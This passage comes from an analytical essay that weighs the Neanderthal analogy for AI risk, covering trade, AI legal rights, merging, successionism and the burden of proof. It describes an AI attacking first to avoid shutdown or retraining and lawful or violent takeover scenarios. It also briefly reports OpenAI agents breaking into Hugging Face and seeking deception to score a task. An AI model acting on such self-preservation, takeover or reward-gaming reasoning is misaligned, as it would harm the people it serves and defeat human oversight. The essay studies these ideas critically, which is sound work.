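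Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2008) later offered an explanation of why modern humans might have started trading. *Coevolution of human speech and trade* models a process in which speech made trade easier and trade made speech more useful. The process could settle into several stable outcomes. An outcome with both speech and trade was relatively likely, though not inevitable, for a species that evolved in Africa, where the climate supported fairly dense populations.

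If the trade theory is right, it weakens the hope that trade would protect people from AI. In that theory, modern humans became stronger competitors by trading with one another, and they did not need to trade with Neanderthals to benefit. AI systems could also trade mainly with one another, and a person who took an hour to answer might be a slow and expensive partner for them.

### Revived Neanderthals

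Even an AI that gained nothing from trade might decide that a war was not worth fighting. Matthew Barnett (2023) made a related point in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, by turning the Neanderthal analogy around. He imagined that people brought back the Neanderthals, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrated them into society, and that there were eventually enough of them to defeat everyone else if they joined forces.

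Barnett doubted that they would wipe us out, at least in the near to medium term. He thought they could do it but probably would not want to, even if their values differed substantially from ours. Anyone who predicted our extinction should therefore explain plausibly how it would happen, and he thought it reasonable to ask the same of people who predict extinction by AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the comment Barnett was answering had been about taking over the world. Greenblatt thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely, but that extinction would be unlikely even if AI did take over.

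In July 2024, in comments on the forum post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argued that war destroys resources and that an AI that tried to conquer the world would face resistance from other AIs as well as from people, and could lose everything if it failed. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead argue for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. Barnett also doubted that all AIs would unite against all humans, since a future war might have people and AIs on both sides.

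Erich Grunewald replied the same day that these points applied equally to the real Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for modern humans too, and the Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back. Peaceful trade might have avoided those risks. No single person controlled modern humans, who probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals died out anyway, in Grunewald's view largely because of what modern humans did. Barnett accepted that such extinctions sometimes happen, but denied that we should expect them by default.

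The strength of Grunewald's reply depends on how the Neanderthals disappeared. If modern humans outcompeted them for food, the dangers of fighting could not have saved them, because modern humans did not need to fight. AI could displace people in the same way, and Grunewald mentions competition for land and energy as a parallel. If violence was the main cause, an important difference is that, as far as anyone knows, the two populations had no common courts or police. A band that killed its neighbours for their valley risked revenge at most. Revived Neanderthals who did the same would also face prison, and they could buy the valley instead.

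Much of what makes the thought experiment reassuring may not apply to AI. Revived Neanderthals would presumably grow up in human families, make friends and perhaps marry into other families. They would also take many years to reach adulthood. If their numbers grew by 2% a year, they would double every 35 years, which would give people time to notice problems and change the law. But a company can double the number of copies of an AI model as soon as it has the chips to run them.

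An AI that obeyed the law might still be dangerous. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the 2024 discussion, imagined AI systems that took control without violence and then decided that people were using too many resources. They would use legal means to reduce people's rights and then their numbers, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett thought a lawful takeover would be much better than a violent one, and not very bad in itself.

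Laws protect the weaker party only if someone with power has a reason to enforce them. AIs might keep the laws that protect human property because the same laws would protect their own. But powerful groups have often protected themselves while denying others the same protection. In the 1850s, American law protected white citizens' property and treated enslaved people as part of that property.

### Legal rights for AI

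Under present law, an AI cannot take the lawful route that Barnett describes, because it cannot own property or enforce a contract. The company that owns it may delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict more likely. A company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Threats of punishment would hardly deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

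They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The payoffs are invented to illustrate the point:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had held back.

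Salib and Goldstein think that a ban on switching AIs off would not solve the problem, because people would give something up for little in return and an AI could not trust them to keep the ban. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total exceeds the 5,000 it could gain from a surprise attack, so both do better by continuing to trade. Barnett (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper on the forum and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts.

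The calculation counts a benefit in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later benefits would in general simply mean that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 / *d*

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. The risk of betrayal has the same effect. If an AI thought there was a 0.1% chance that people would shut it down before each exchange, all its future trade would be worth about 3,000, and a surprise attack would be worth more. In this model, trade keeps the peace only if the AI is patient and trusts people to go on trading.

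Some AI systems might have no future trade to protect, because a company may start an agent for a single task and stop it when the task is finished. Such an agent cannot expect to benefit from 1,667 exchanges unless it cares about what later copies will receive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been concerned with how a program would score their current task.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other's workers with cheap copies of its own, and the two sides were much more evenly matched than people and a superintelligence would be.

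The balance of power affects what the weaker side can expect from peace. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than that. But suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%. Fighting is then worth about 94% of all resources to the AI (0.95 × 99%) and about 5% to humans. The AI would accept peace only if humans kept less than about 6%. People would survive under such an agreement, but the AI would have displaced them almost as completely as if it had won the war.

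Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from them. To keep AIs from growing too powerful, they would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their activities private. But companies already copy their models whenever customers want more work done. In the bread example, the human wage falls to 10 cents an hour whether the machines copy themselves or their owners copy them, so a limit on copying would have to apply to companies as well.

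## Whether merging with a successor, or being replaced by it, counts as survival

Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Some of it affects the immune system, and one stretch raises the risk of severe Covid-19. There are roughly seven billion such people, and together they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 140 million Neanderthals would. That is about 2,000 times the highest usual estimate of the Neanderthal population at any one time. If survival means leaving copies of one's genes, the Neanderthals have survived very successfully.

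Hardly anyone would say that Neanderthals survive because modern humans carry some of their DNA. No Neanderthal population, language or way of life is left, and no Neanderthal has any influence over the future. Natural selection also removed many of the Neanderthal genes that harmed the modern humans who inherited them, so most of the remaining DNA either helps modern humans or does them little harm.

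People who hope that humanity will survive AI may mean the survival of particular people, a lineage, a culture or values. A lineage survives if its members have descendants. A culture survives if later generations keep its language, skills and customs. Values survive if what people cared about still affects what happens.

The Neanderthal lineage partly survived. Anyone who lived that long ago and has living descendants is probably an ancestor of everyone alive today, so some Neanderthals are as much our ancestors as the modern humans they met. Almost nothing of their culture survived, although some archaeologists think modern humans may have learned from them how to make a bone hide-smoothing tool that leatherworkers still use. Nobody knows much about their values. They must have cared about their children, but that value survived because modern humans already had it.

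### The case for merging

In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", Sam Altman reasoned from a conflict between two species and proposed that people avoid it by merging with the other species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his prediction that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. He thought people could either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system and then has no further role.) AI Impacts quotes a passage in which he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he wanted a single team whose members all cared about one another.

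Altman's idea of a merge ranged from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. A friendship would not remove the conflict that worried him, since friends can still want the same thing and fight over it. Electrodes might remove it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of humans and machines. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence. Musk has also backed technology to amplify the brain so that people keep an advantage, according to an Axios report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026).

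A supporter of merging could cite the Neanderthals as a precedent. Neanderthals who had children with modern humans may have billions of living descendants, and the rest have none, so merging was the best outcome available for anyone who cared about the lineage.

Neanderthal DNA survives through the children of mixed couples. Those children probably grew up among modern humans, so the Neanderthal lineage continued in a society that Neanderthals did not run.

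Merging with AI has no direct biological counterpart either, because an AI has no genes and cannot have a child with anyone. This removes a protection that Neanderthal parents had. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, however much stronger one parent's people may be. No such rule would govern a merge between a brain and a computer. Suppose the two start by doing equal amounts of a person's thinking, and the computer's capacity then doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After *n* years the brain's share is

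1 / (1 + 2^*n*)

After six years it is about 1.5%, which is less than the Neanderthal share of most people's DNA.

Even if the human part of a merged mind did only a small share of the thinking, it might still decide what the whole mind wanted. The hypothalamus, similarly, makes up about 0.3% of the brain's weight, yet it helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the rest of the brain does much of its planning in response. For the human part to have this role, the far more capable computer would have to keep serving the brain's wishes, so merging would require developers to solve the alignment problem first.

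A person could also try to outlive their brain through mind uploading, which would copy the brain's structure in enough detail for a computer to run it. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, writes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitized if he dies too early. If technicians copied a brain without harming it, the person and the copy could meet, and it would be odd to call them one individual. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters, and that people have most of what they want from survival if someone in the future has their memories, intentions and character. Others would say that the uploaded person has died and been replaced by a good imitation.

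### Consent to a merge

Tegmark objects that the public has not agreed to merge with machines. He told The World that he did not like the idea of someone in San Francisco deciding that his son would do so, and that his family might not want it. He called merging an "incredibly radical thing" to force on everyone without a democratic decision.

Altman has since described a more voluntary merge. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that it will happen slowly, and that some people will probably "plug in" while many choose to live much as before. That answers Tegmark only if refusing remains practical. It is increasingly hard to park a car or open a bank account without a smartphone, even though nobody is required to own one. If people with implants did better work, employers would prefer them, and parents might feel they had to choose implants for their children.

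People who refused to merge could end up in the Neanderthals' position, with enhanced humans in the role of *Homo sapiens*. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium where a biologist excited about merging said that only a select group would make it to the next evolutionary stage. Torres thinks enhanced beings would have no reason to keep ordinary people, who would be useless to them and would take up resources. This is plausible if enhanced beings care only about usefulness. But they would have begun as people, with parents and friends who had not merged, and people do not usually abandon their relatives for being less productive.

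Altman could also reply that consent is irrelevant because nobody can prevent the change. The Debrief, in a report on the brain-interface company Merge Labs, quotes his 2017 view that superhuman AI and brain-machine interfaces are "going to happen" unless people destroy themselves first. Even if he is right about the technology, that would not settle who decides how people use it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, says that approximately 8.3 billion people, the population of the world, do not want digital beings to take over. That figure is rhetorical and does not come from a survey, but it is hard to call a plan humanity's choice when it affects everyone and has so few known supporters.

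### Mind children

Some writers think AI could carry on the human lineage without merging with humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "the children of our minds". In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he cheerfully concluded that the human race was "in its last century". He expected machines to take over their own design and construction, after which they would no longer need people.

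In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of the person shape the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks most have been cultural for at least the last 10,000 years. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, laughter and respect for law, and those systems will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson concludes that fighting AIs because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection generally favours instincts to support one's descendants.

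Hanson compares AI with people who might one day settle in space. He rejects the argument that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate. His reasons are that no space people exist yet, and that they and the people then on Earth would all be descendants of people alive now. In his view, AIs are likewise descendants who will spread into a "space" of possible minds.

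His definition of a gene makes it very easy to have descendants. If modern humans learned from the Neanderthals how to smooth hides, they became the Neanderthals' descendants in that respect, even if they later drove them out of the valley. It is reasonable to say that something of the Neanderthals survived, but that would not have given them a reason to welcome modern humans.

Natural selection is also a poor guide to what people should want. It favours having as many surviving children as possible, but most people rightly feel no duty to do so. Even on Hanson's terms, people have reason to protect the children they already have from new descendants who might displace them. He accepts that some hostility toward space settlers might make sense for people whose descendants would be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception covers almost everyone, because nobody's biological children will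 be as well suited to a world of machine minds as the machines are.

Hanson's argument is strongest if AI systems inherit friendship and respect for law, but such systems would be unlikely to harm people anyway. A system that wiped people out would have inherited very little of what he lists. He considered that danger remote, partly because he thought in 2023 that AI was at least decades from replacing people at most work tasks, a forecast that now looks far too slow.

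When asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, the computer scientist Richard Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He also argues against controlling AI by comparing it to a child. He asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Parents would reject the button because they love the child and killing it would be wrong. But they do control small children closely, and they expect the police to stop a grown-up child who attacks people, so someone can think of an AI as a child and still want to be able to stop it.

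### Successionism and its critics

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Samuel encountered it at a September 2025 symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor". Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organizer, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

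A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. By this standard, the Neanderthals would have survived if a modern human had written down their stories.

Samuel replies that value is always value *to* someone, and that people are valuable to themselves and one another. Few parents would swap their child for a happier and more talented one, even if the swap increased the world's total happiness and talent. A successionist can answer that such loyalty is admirable in a parent but too narrow a basis for deciding the whole future of consciousness.

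Even from Faggella's cosmic point of view, it is unclear why humans would have to die out. A successor could spread through space and leave Earth alone, giving up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The research organization Forethought suggests a similar deal, in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. A successionist who refused such a deal would be insisting on human extinction for a tiny gain.

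Faggella's argument also depends on AI being conscious. If it is not, replacing people with AI would put the flame out. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, since a model trained on human descriptions of feelings can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, thinks AI can already be ruled out as a successor. He argues that ethics depends on feeling pain, joy and love through a biological nervous system, which nobody can manufacture or simulate, and that an AI without one would resemble a psychopath who has learned to imitate sympathy. The comparison is a useful warning, but some people are born unable to feel physical pain and still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Stewart also assumes that only a biological nervous system could produce feelings, which is much of what a successionist would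 dispute.

Successionists sometimes accuse their opponents of prejudice. In 2015, as Samuel recounts, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting to digital minds taking over. Peter Singer and other philosophers use "speciesism" to mean giving a being's interests less weight simply because of its species. If AIs can suffer, the objection to speciesism is a good reason not to ignore their suffering, but it doesn't justify letting them displace people. Anyone who takes that objection seriously should also object to the loss of eight billion people, who have interests of their own.

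Torres agrees that successionism is dangerous but considers the label misleading, and criticizes both Samuel and Häggström, who wrote a 2026 article about successionists, for using it. Torres argues that it draws attention to people who want to build a successor from scratch, and away from a larger group who want humans to turn themselves into something else. People in this larger group may strongly object to an AI takeover, but Torres thinks their plans would also end the human species. Torres therefore distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans continue alongside the new beings, from a "replacement view", in which they do not.

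When a *New York Times* columnist asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated at length. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that he eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Whether that counts as wanting humanity to survive depends on how much people can change and still be human.

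When one species gradually evolves into another, the older species no longer exists, but its lineage continues. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction. It will presumably happen to *Homo sapiens* even without AI if our descendants last long enough. Torres calls people who want transformation "pro-extinctionists", a label that therefore groups together people who want very different outcomes. If everyone freely chose small changes over thousands of years, the species might end without anyone losing anything they cared about. If a few people became digital beings and the rest died out, nearly all human lineages would end, much as nearly all Neanderthal lineages did.

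Musk is also difficult to classify. In a 2014 tweet, which opens Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that people were not just a biological bootloader. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a biological bootloader. Some critics took this as support for replacing humanity, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) noted that he was still warning about the risks of AI. In a December interview, translated by the Chinese site Huxiu, he sided with humanity and hoped that a superintelligence would protect people. These statements are compatible, because a superintelligence could spread to the stars while people kept living on Earth.

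Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and that people will be drawn to ideas that make replacement seem good. One way to relieve the discomfort is to dwell on the worst of humanity, so that its end seems less tragic. This may well explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI, but it does not show that the view is false. Fear of death could equally explain why others reject it.

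### Survival without control

Neanderthal genes survived without a Neanderthal population, whereas people might keep their population, culture and comforts and lose only control over the future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls support for this outcome "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism. She reports that many people she met in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. One version she discusses comes from the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

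Teslo asks how people would consent to such a regime and what democracy would mean under it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea in November 2026, after Axios reported that some of the company's staff were open to giving superintelligent systems some decision-making power. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote that AI should stay under democratic control, and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up self-determination. Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei or any other AI executive has a workable alternative. He thinks the only plan that avoids a handover without being worse than one is not to build superintelligence.

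Forethought argues that people should not expect their values to last, because human values will change enormously over long periods even without AI. That is probably true. A European from 1500 would find much of modern life shocking. But the people who abandoned the values of 1500 did so by arguing, rebelling and changing their minds, and they had to live with the results. If an AI chose humanity's future values, people might end up with equally unfamiliar ones without taking any part in the change.

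### Whether displacement would be bad

Hoel and Faggella could agree on every fact about the Neanderthals and still disagree about AI. Hoel would conclude that people should not casually build a successor, and Faggella that they should build a worthy one and let it take over. Both can accept the analogy's prediction that a more capable successor would displace humans. To decide whether that would be bad, they would have to agree on what is worth preserving, and evidence about the Neanderthals cannot settle that question.

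People today cannot easily judge whether the Neanderthals' disappearance was a loss, because they descend mainly from the population that replaced them. Many would say it turned out well, since otherwise they would not exist. An AI that had replaced humanity could say the same about our disappearance, and its judgment would be no better evidence that the replacement had been good for the people who lived through it.

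It would also matter how the displacement happened, even though archaeologists would find that the Neanderthals had disappeared in either case. One Neanderthal band may have died in a raid, while the grandchildren of another may have grown up speaking a modern human language and never thought of themselves as the last of their kind.

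## How much weight the analogy can bear as evidence

The Neanderthals are a single case. Their fate is evidence about AI only if the two situations are alike in the ways that decided the outcome.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy draws a conclusion about a target from a source that people know more about. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. In the Neanderthal analogy, the known similarity is that an established population faces a more capable newcomer, and the projected similarity is that the established population is displaced.

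Similarities support an analogy's conclusion only if they are relevant to it, no matter how many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

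Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, therefore sets two conditions. In the source, the known similarities must have a clear connection to the further feature. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. For the Neanderthals, the connection would be whatever caused their extinction, and each proposed cause makes a different similarity important:

| Main cause of the extinction | What would have to be true of AI |
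|---|---|
| Modern humans' greater intelligence | AI becomes more intelligent than people, and this gives it power over them |
| Competition for food and land | AI needs much of what people live on |
| Modern humans' greater numbers | AI systems multiply quickly and crowd people out |
| Bad luck in small, scattered groups | People first become few and scattered |
| Interbreeding | No close counterpart |

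Tegmark's version depends on the explanation in the top row, but the analogy would still have some use if modern humans prevailed through numbers. Erich Grunewald, in the 2024 forum discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, noted that AIs might greatly outnumber people and multiply faster, much as modern humans probably outnumbered Neanderthals. The parallel is loose, because every additional modern human had to eat, whereas copies of a model crowd people out only through the electricity and land they use or the jobs they take. Until researchers know which explanation is right, nobody can say which similarities between AI and modern humans matter most.

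### Whether extinction is the default

Matthew Barnett answered Grunewald by separating two claims. The weaker claim is that when two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence with the other. The stronger claim is that this generally happens unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values, because almost any goal leads it to pursue aims that destroy the other. Barnett accepted the weaker claim but rejected the stronger one, which he thought many people in the effective altruism movement believed.

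One example is enough to show that a more intelligent species sometimes drives a less intelligent one extinct. The Neanderthals would be one if they were less intelligent than modern humans and modern humans caused their extinction, but Barnett called the evidence about their intelligence rather weak. The West African black rhino is a safer example.

The extinction of the Neanderthals is a single case, so it cannot establish that a less intelligent population usually dies out when it meets a more intelligent one. Researchers would also need to look at cases in which the less intelligent population survived.

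The exception for shared values is even harder to test. Modern humans presumably wanted much the same things as Neanderthals, including food, safety and healthy children, but each group wanted them mainly for itself. If that counts as sharing values, the Neanderthals' extinction is evidence that shared values offer little protection. If it does not, giving an AI human-like desires would not protect people unless it also cared what happened to them.

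Barnett also argued that the reasoning behind the default claim would predict conflicts that haven't happened. He did not fully share the values of almost anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of humanity had not violently taken power from him. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are enough to cause conflict, but it is weaker against a claim about very unequal populations, since none of Barnett's neighbours could defeat everyone else.

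He agreed that the weaker claim, that displacement sometimes happens, might be enough to show that AI is risky, but said it implied fewer concrete policies. It is a reason to test AI systems carefully, but a ban on building superintelligence is much easier to defend if displacement is the normal result.

### A Bayesian estimate

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much one extinction should change someone's mind. Suppose that a person who has not yet considered the Neanderthals gives the default claim a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, the Neanderthals' extinction was very likely, with a probability of, say, 0.9. If it is false and chance and numbers decided the outcome, suppose that the probability was 0.5. After taking the extinction into account, the person should give the default claim a probability of

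(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

The increase is modest because the extinction was less than twice as likely if the default claim is true as if it is false.

The 0.5 is the most doubtful of these invented numbers. In the simplest models of random drift, where neither population has an advantage, each population's chance of eventually replacing the other equals its starting share of the total. If there were ten modern humans for every Neanderthal, modern humans would have replaced them by chance 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. With 0.91 in place of 0.5, the answer stays at about 20%, so the extinction is no evidence for the default claim. Someone who thought that two equally able populations would nearly always coexist might use 0.1 instead and get 69%.

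These figures are calculated as though AI were another human population. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that the Neanderthals' experience is relevant to AI should average 31% and 20%, which gives about 26%.

Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Most learned as children that the Neanderthals died out, and this may already have influenced their starting estimate. They should not raise that estimate again just because an essay about AI reminds them of the extinction.

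### The other vanished human species

Hoel's argument mentions more than the Neanderthals. On his count, eight other human species existed 300,000 years ago and all of them are gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a common guideline that several analogies supporting the same conclusion make an argument stronger. If each of the eight extinctions were independent and 1.8 times as likely under the default claim, together they would multiply the odds by

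1.8⁸ ≈ 110

The odds on the default claim would rise from four to one against to more than 27 to one in favour, a probability of about 96%.

But the extinctions were not independent. The same species survived each time, so any advantage that helped modern humans replace the Neanderthals could also have helped them replace the others. Several of these species probably lived in small populations and went through the same changes in climate. If one cause explains all eight extinctions, the right figure could be close to the 31% for one. Some of the eight may not belong on the list. For example, nobody knows whether modern humans ever met *Homo naledi*.

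The extinction of eight other human species could be good evidence that *Homo sapiens* is dangerous to species living near it. It is much weaker evidence about what more intelligent species do in general, because *Homo sapiens* was the survivor in every case.

### How the choice of cases steers the answer

A writer who compares people to the West African black rhino will predict extinction, while one who chooses gorillas will predict survival in whatever places the stronger species leaves alone. A comparison with dogs suggests a comfortable life under someone else's control. Cattle could support almost any prediction. With a population of about 1.5 billion, they are extremely successful by number, but they are among the worst-off animals in terms of control over their own lives, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

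A fairer method is to choose a type of case first and then count every outcome, though the answer still depends on the type chosen. Since 1500, a little over 1% of mammal species (roughly 80 of about 6,000) have died out, mostly because of people. About two-thirds of the genera (groups of related species) of large land mammals disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and human hunting probably contributed. People breed slowly, as the large mammals did, so even a small rise in deaths can cause a long decline. Unlike those mammals, people can recognize a threat and organize against it.

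AI may not be comparable to a species at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard it as a "normal" technology like electricity. They criticize both utopian and dystopian writers for tending to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). No earlier technology has displaced humanity, so someone who compares AI to past technologies will estimate a very low risk of that happening. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are also hard to compare to electricity, because they looked for a way to deceive. But they ran on a company's computers, and in that respect they were still more like a technology than a rival population.

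Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects the idea of two separate populations for another reason. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective form, and that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive. His view is a reasonable description of a company whose staff work with AI, but it fits a company that has replaced its staff with AI much less well.

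The analogy people choose for AI can affect the law as well as forecasts. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases where the choice of analogy influenced internet and AI policy. A legislator who thinks of AI as a product will probably look to safety standards and liability, while one who thinks of it as a rival species may consider a ban.

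### Carlsmith's intuition pump

Joe Carlsmith does not treat the second species argument as a proof. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he calls it "very far from airtight logic" and says he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He had already written a much longer argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
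2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will go as far as disempowering all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions another species. He gave each a probability, and together these implied about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. He put the third premise at 40%, so someone who put it at 80% and agreed with him about the rest would double his original estimate. The Neanderthal analogy does not let people locate their disagreements so precisely.

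An intuition pump can still be useful at an early stage. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and wondered whether metal points would attract lightning too. He proposed a test rather than claiming proof, writing "Let the experiment be made." The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between arguments that make a conclusion more probable and arguments that show it is worth investigating. Carlsmith's use of the analogy is closer to the second kind, as Franklin's was. With AI, however, the decisive experiment would be to build a superintelligence, and if the fear is justified, people might not be able to undo the result.

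### The burden of proof

Because that experiment might be irreversible, some people use the analogy to argue that developers should have to show that a superintelligence would be safe before they build one, rather than critics having to show that it would be dangerous. In Hoel's campfire scene, for example, the Neanderthals who want to invite the strangers in should have to explain why this is safe, while those who are worried need only point out that nobody knows.

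This argument can succeed even if the probability of disaster is fairly low. Suppose that waiting would prevent a catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile if

probability of catastrophe > cost of waiting / cost of catastrophe

If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 1%. The decision might then be the same whether the default claim has a probability of 20% or 31%. But the delay could do great harm if it postponed treatments for deadly diseases.

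The same reasoning could justify stopping almost anything. One reader of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog asked whether people should also stop sending radio signals into space, since some scientists have warned that contact with aliens could be catastrophic. Answering requires estimating how likely that catastrophe is, and a comparison with Neanderthals cannot provide that estimate for aliens or for AI.

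Newport puts the burden of proof on those who warn about superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour explaining how to build fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would want to know why the speaker expected anyone to clone one. An AI safety researcher replied in the comments that the talk would make perfect sense if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars to clone the animal and nearly everyone agreed that they would eventually succeed.

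The reply is persuasive, particularly against the companies. A company that raises money to build superintelligence cannot reasonably object that the idea is too far-fetched to need safety planning, although people who warn about superintelligence should still explain why they think it could arrive. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that anyone who works on artificial general intelligence has a moral obligation to investigate the danger very seriously, and to act on what they find even when that goes against their own interests. This demand is weaker than requiring proof of safety, and much harder to call unreasonable.

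### Criticism of the analogy as rhetoric

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence mainly benefits the companies building AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which Noema published in December 2025, he argues that such talk presents executives as humanity's reluctant guardians, helps justify enormous valuations, and distracts from harm that AI already does. His examples include handheld devices that direct warehouse workers' movements and monitor their toilet breaks. He also thinks people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

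O'Sullivan does not discuss Neanderthals, but part of his criticism applies to the analogy. Modern humans arrived whether the Neanderthals wanted them or not, so a story about a new species can make AI seem equally unstoppable. It can also make a company's decisions look like the behaviour of a rival species. Hoel avoids much of this because in his version the modern humans are invited. He and O'Sullivan reach similar conclusions, since O'Sullivan suggests that the law could require developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it.

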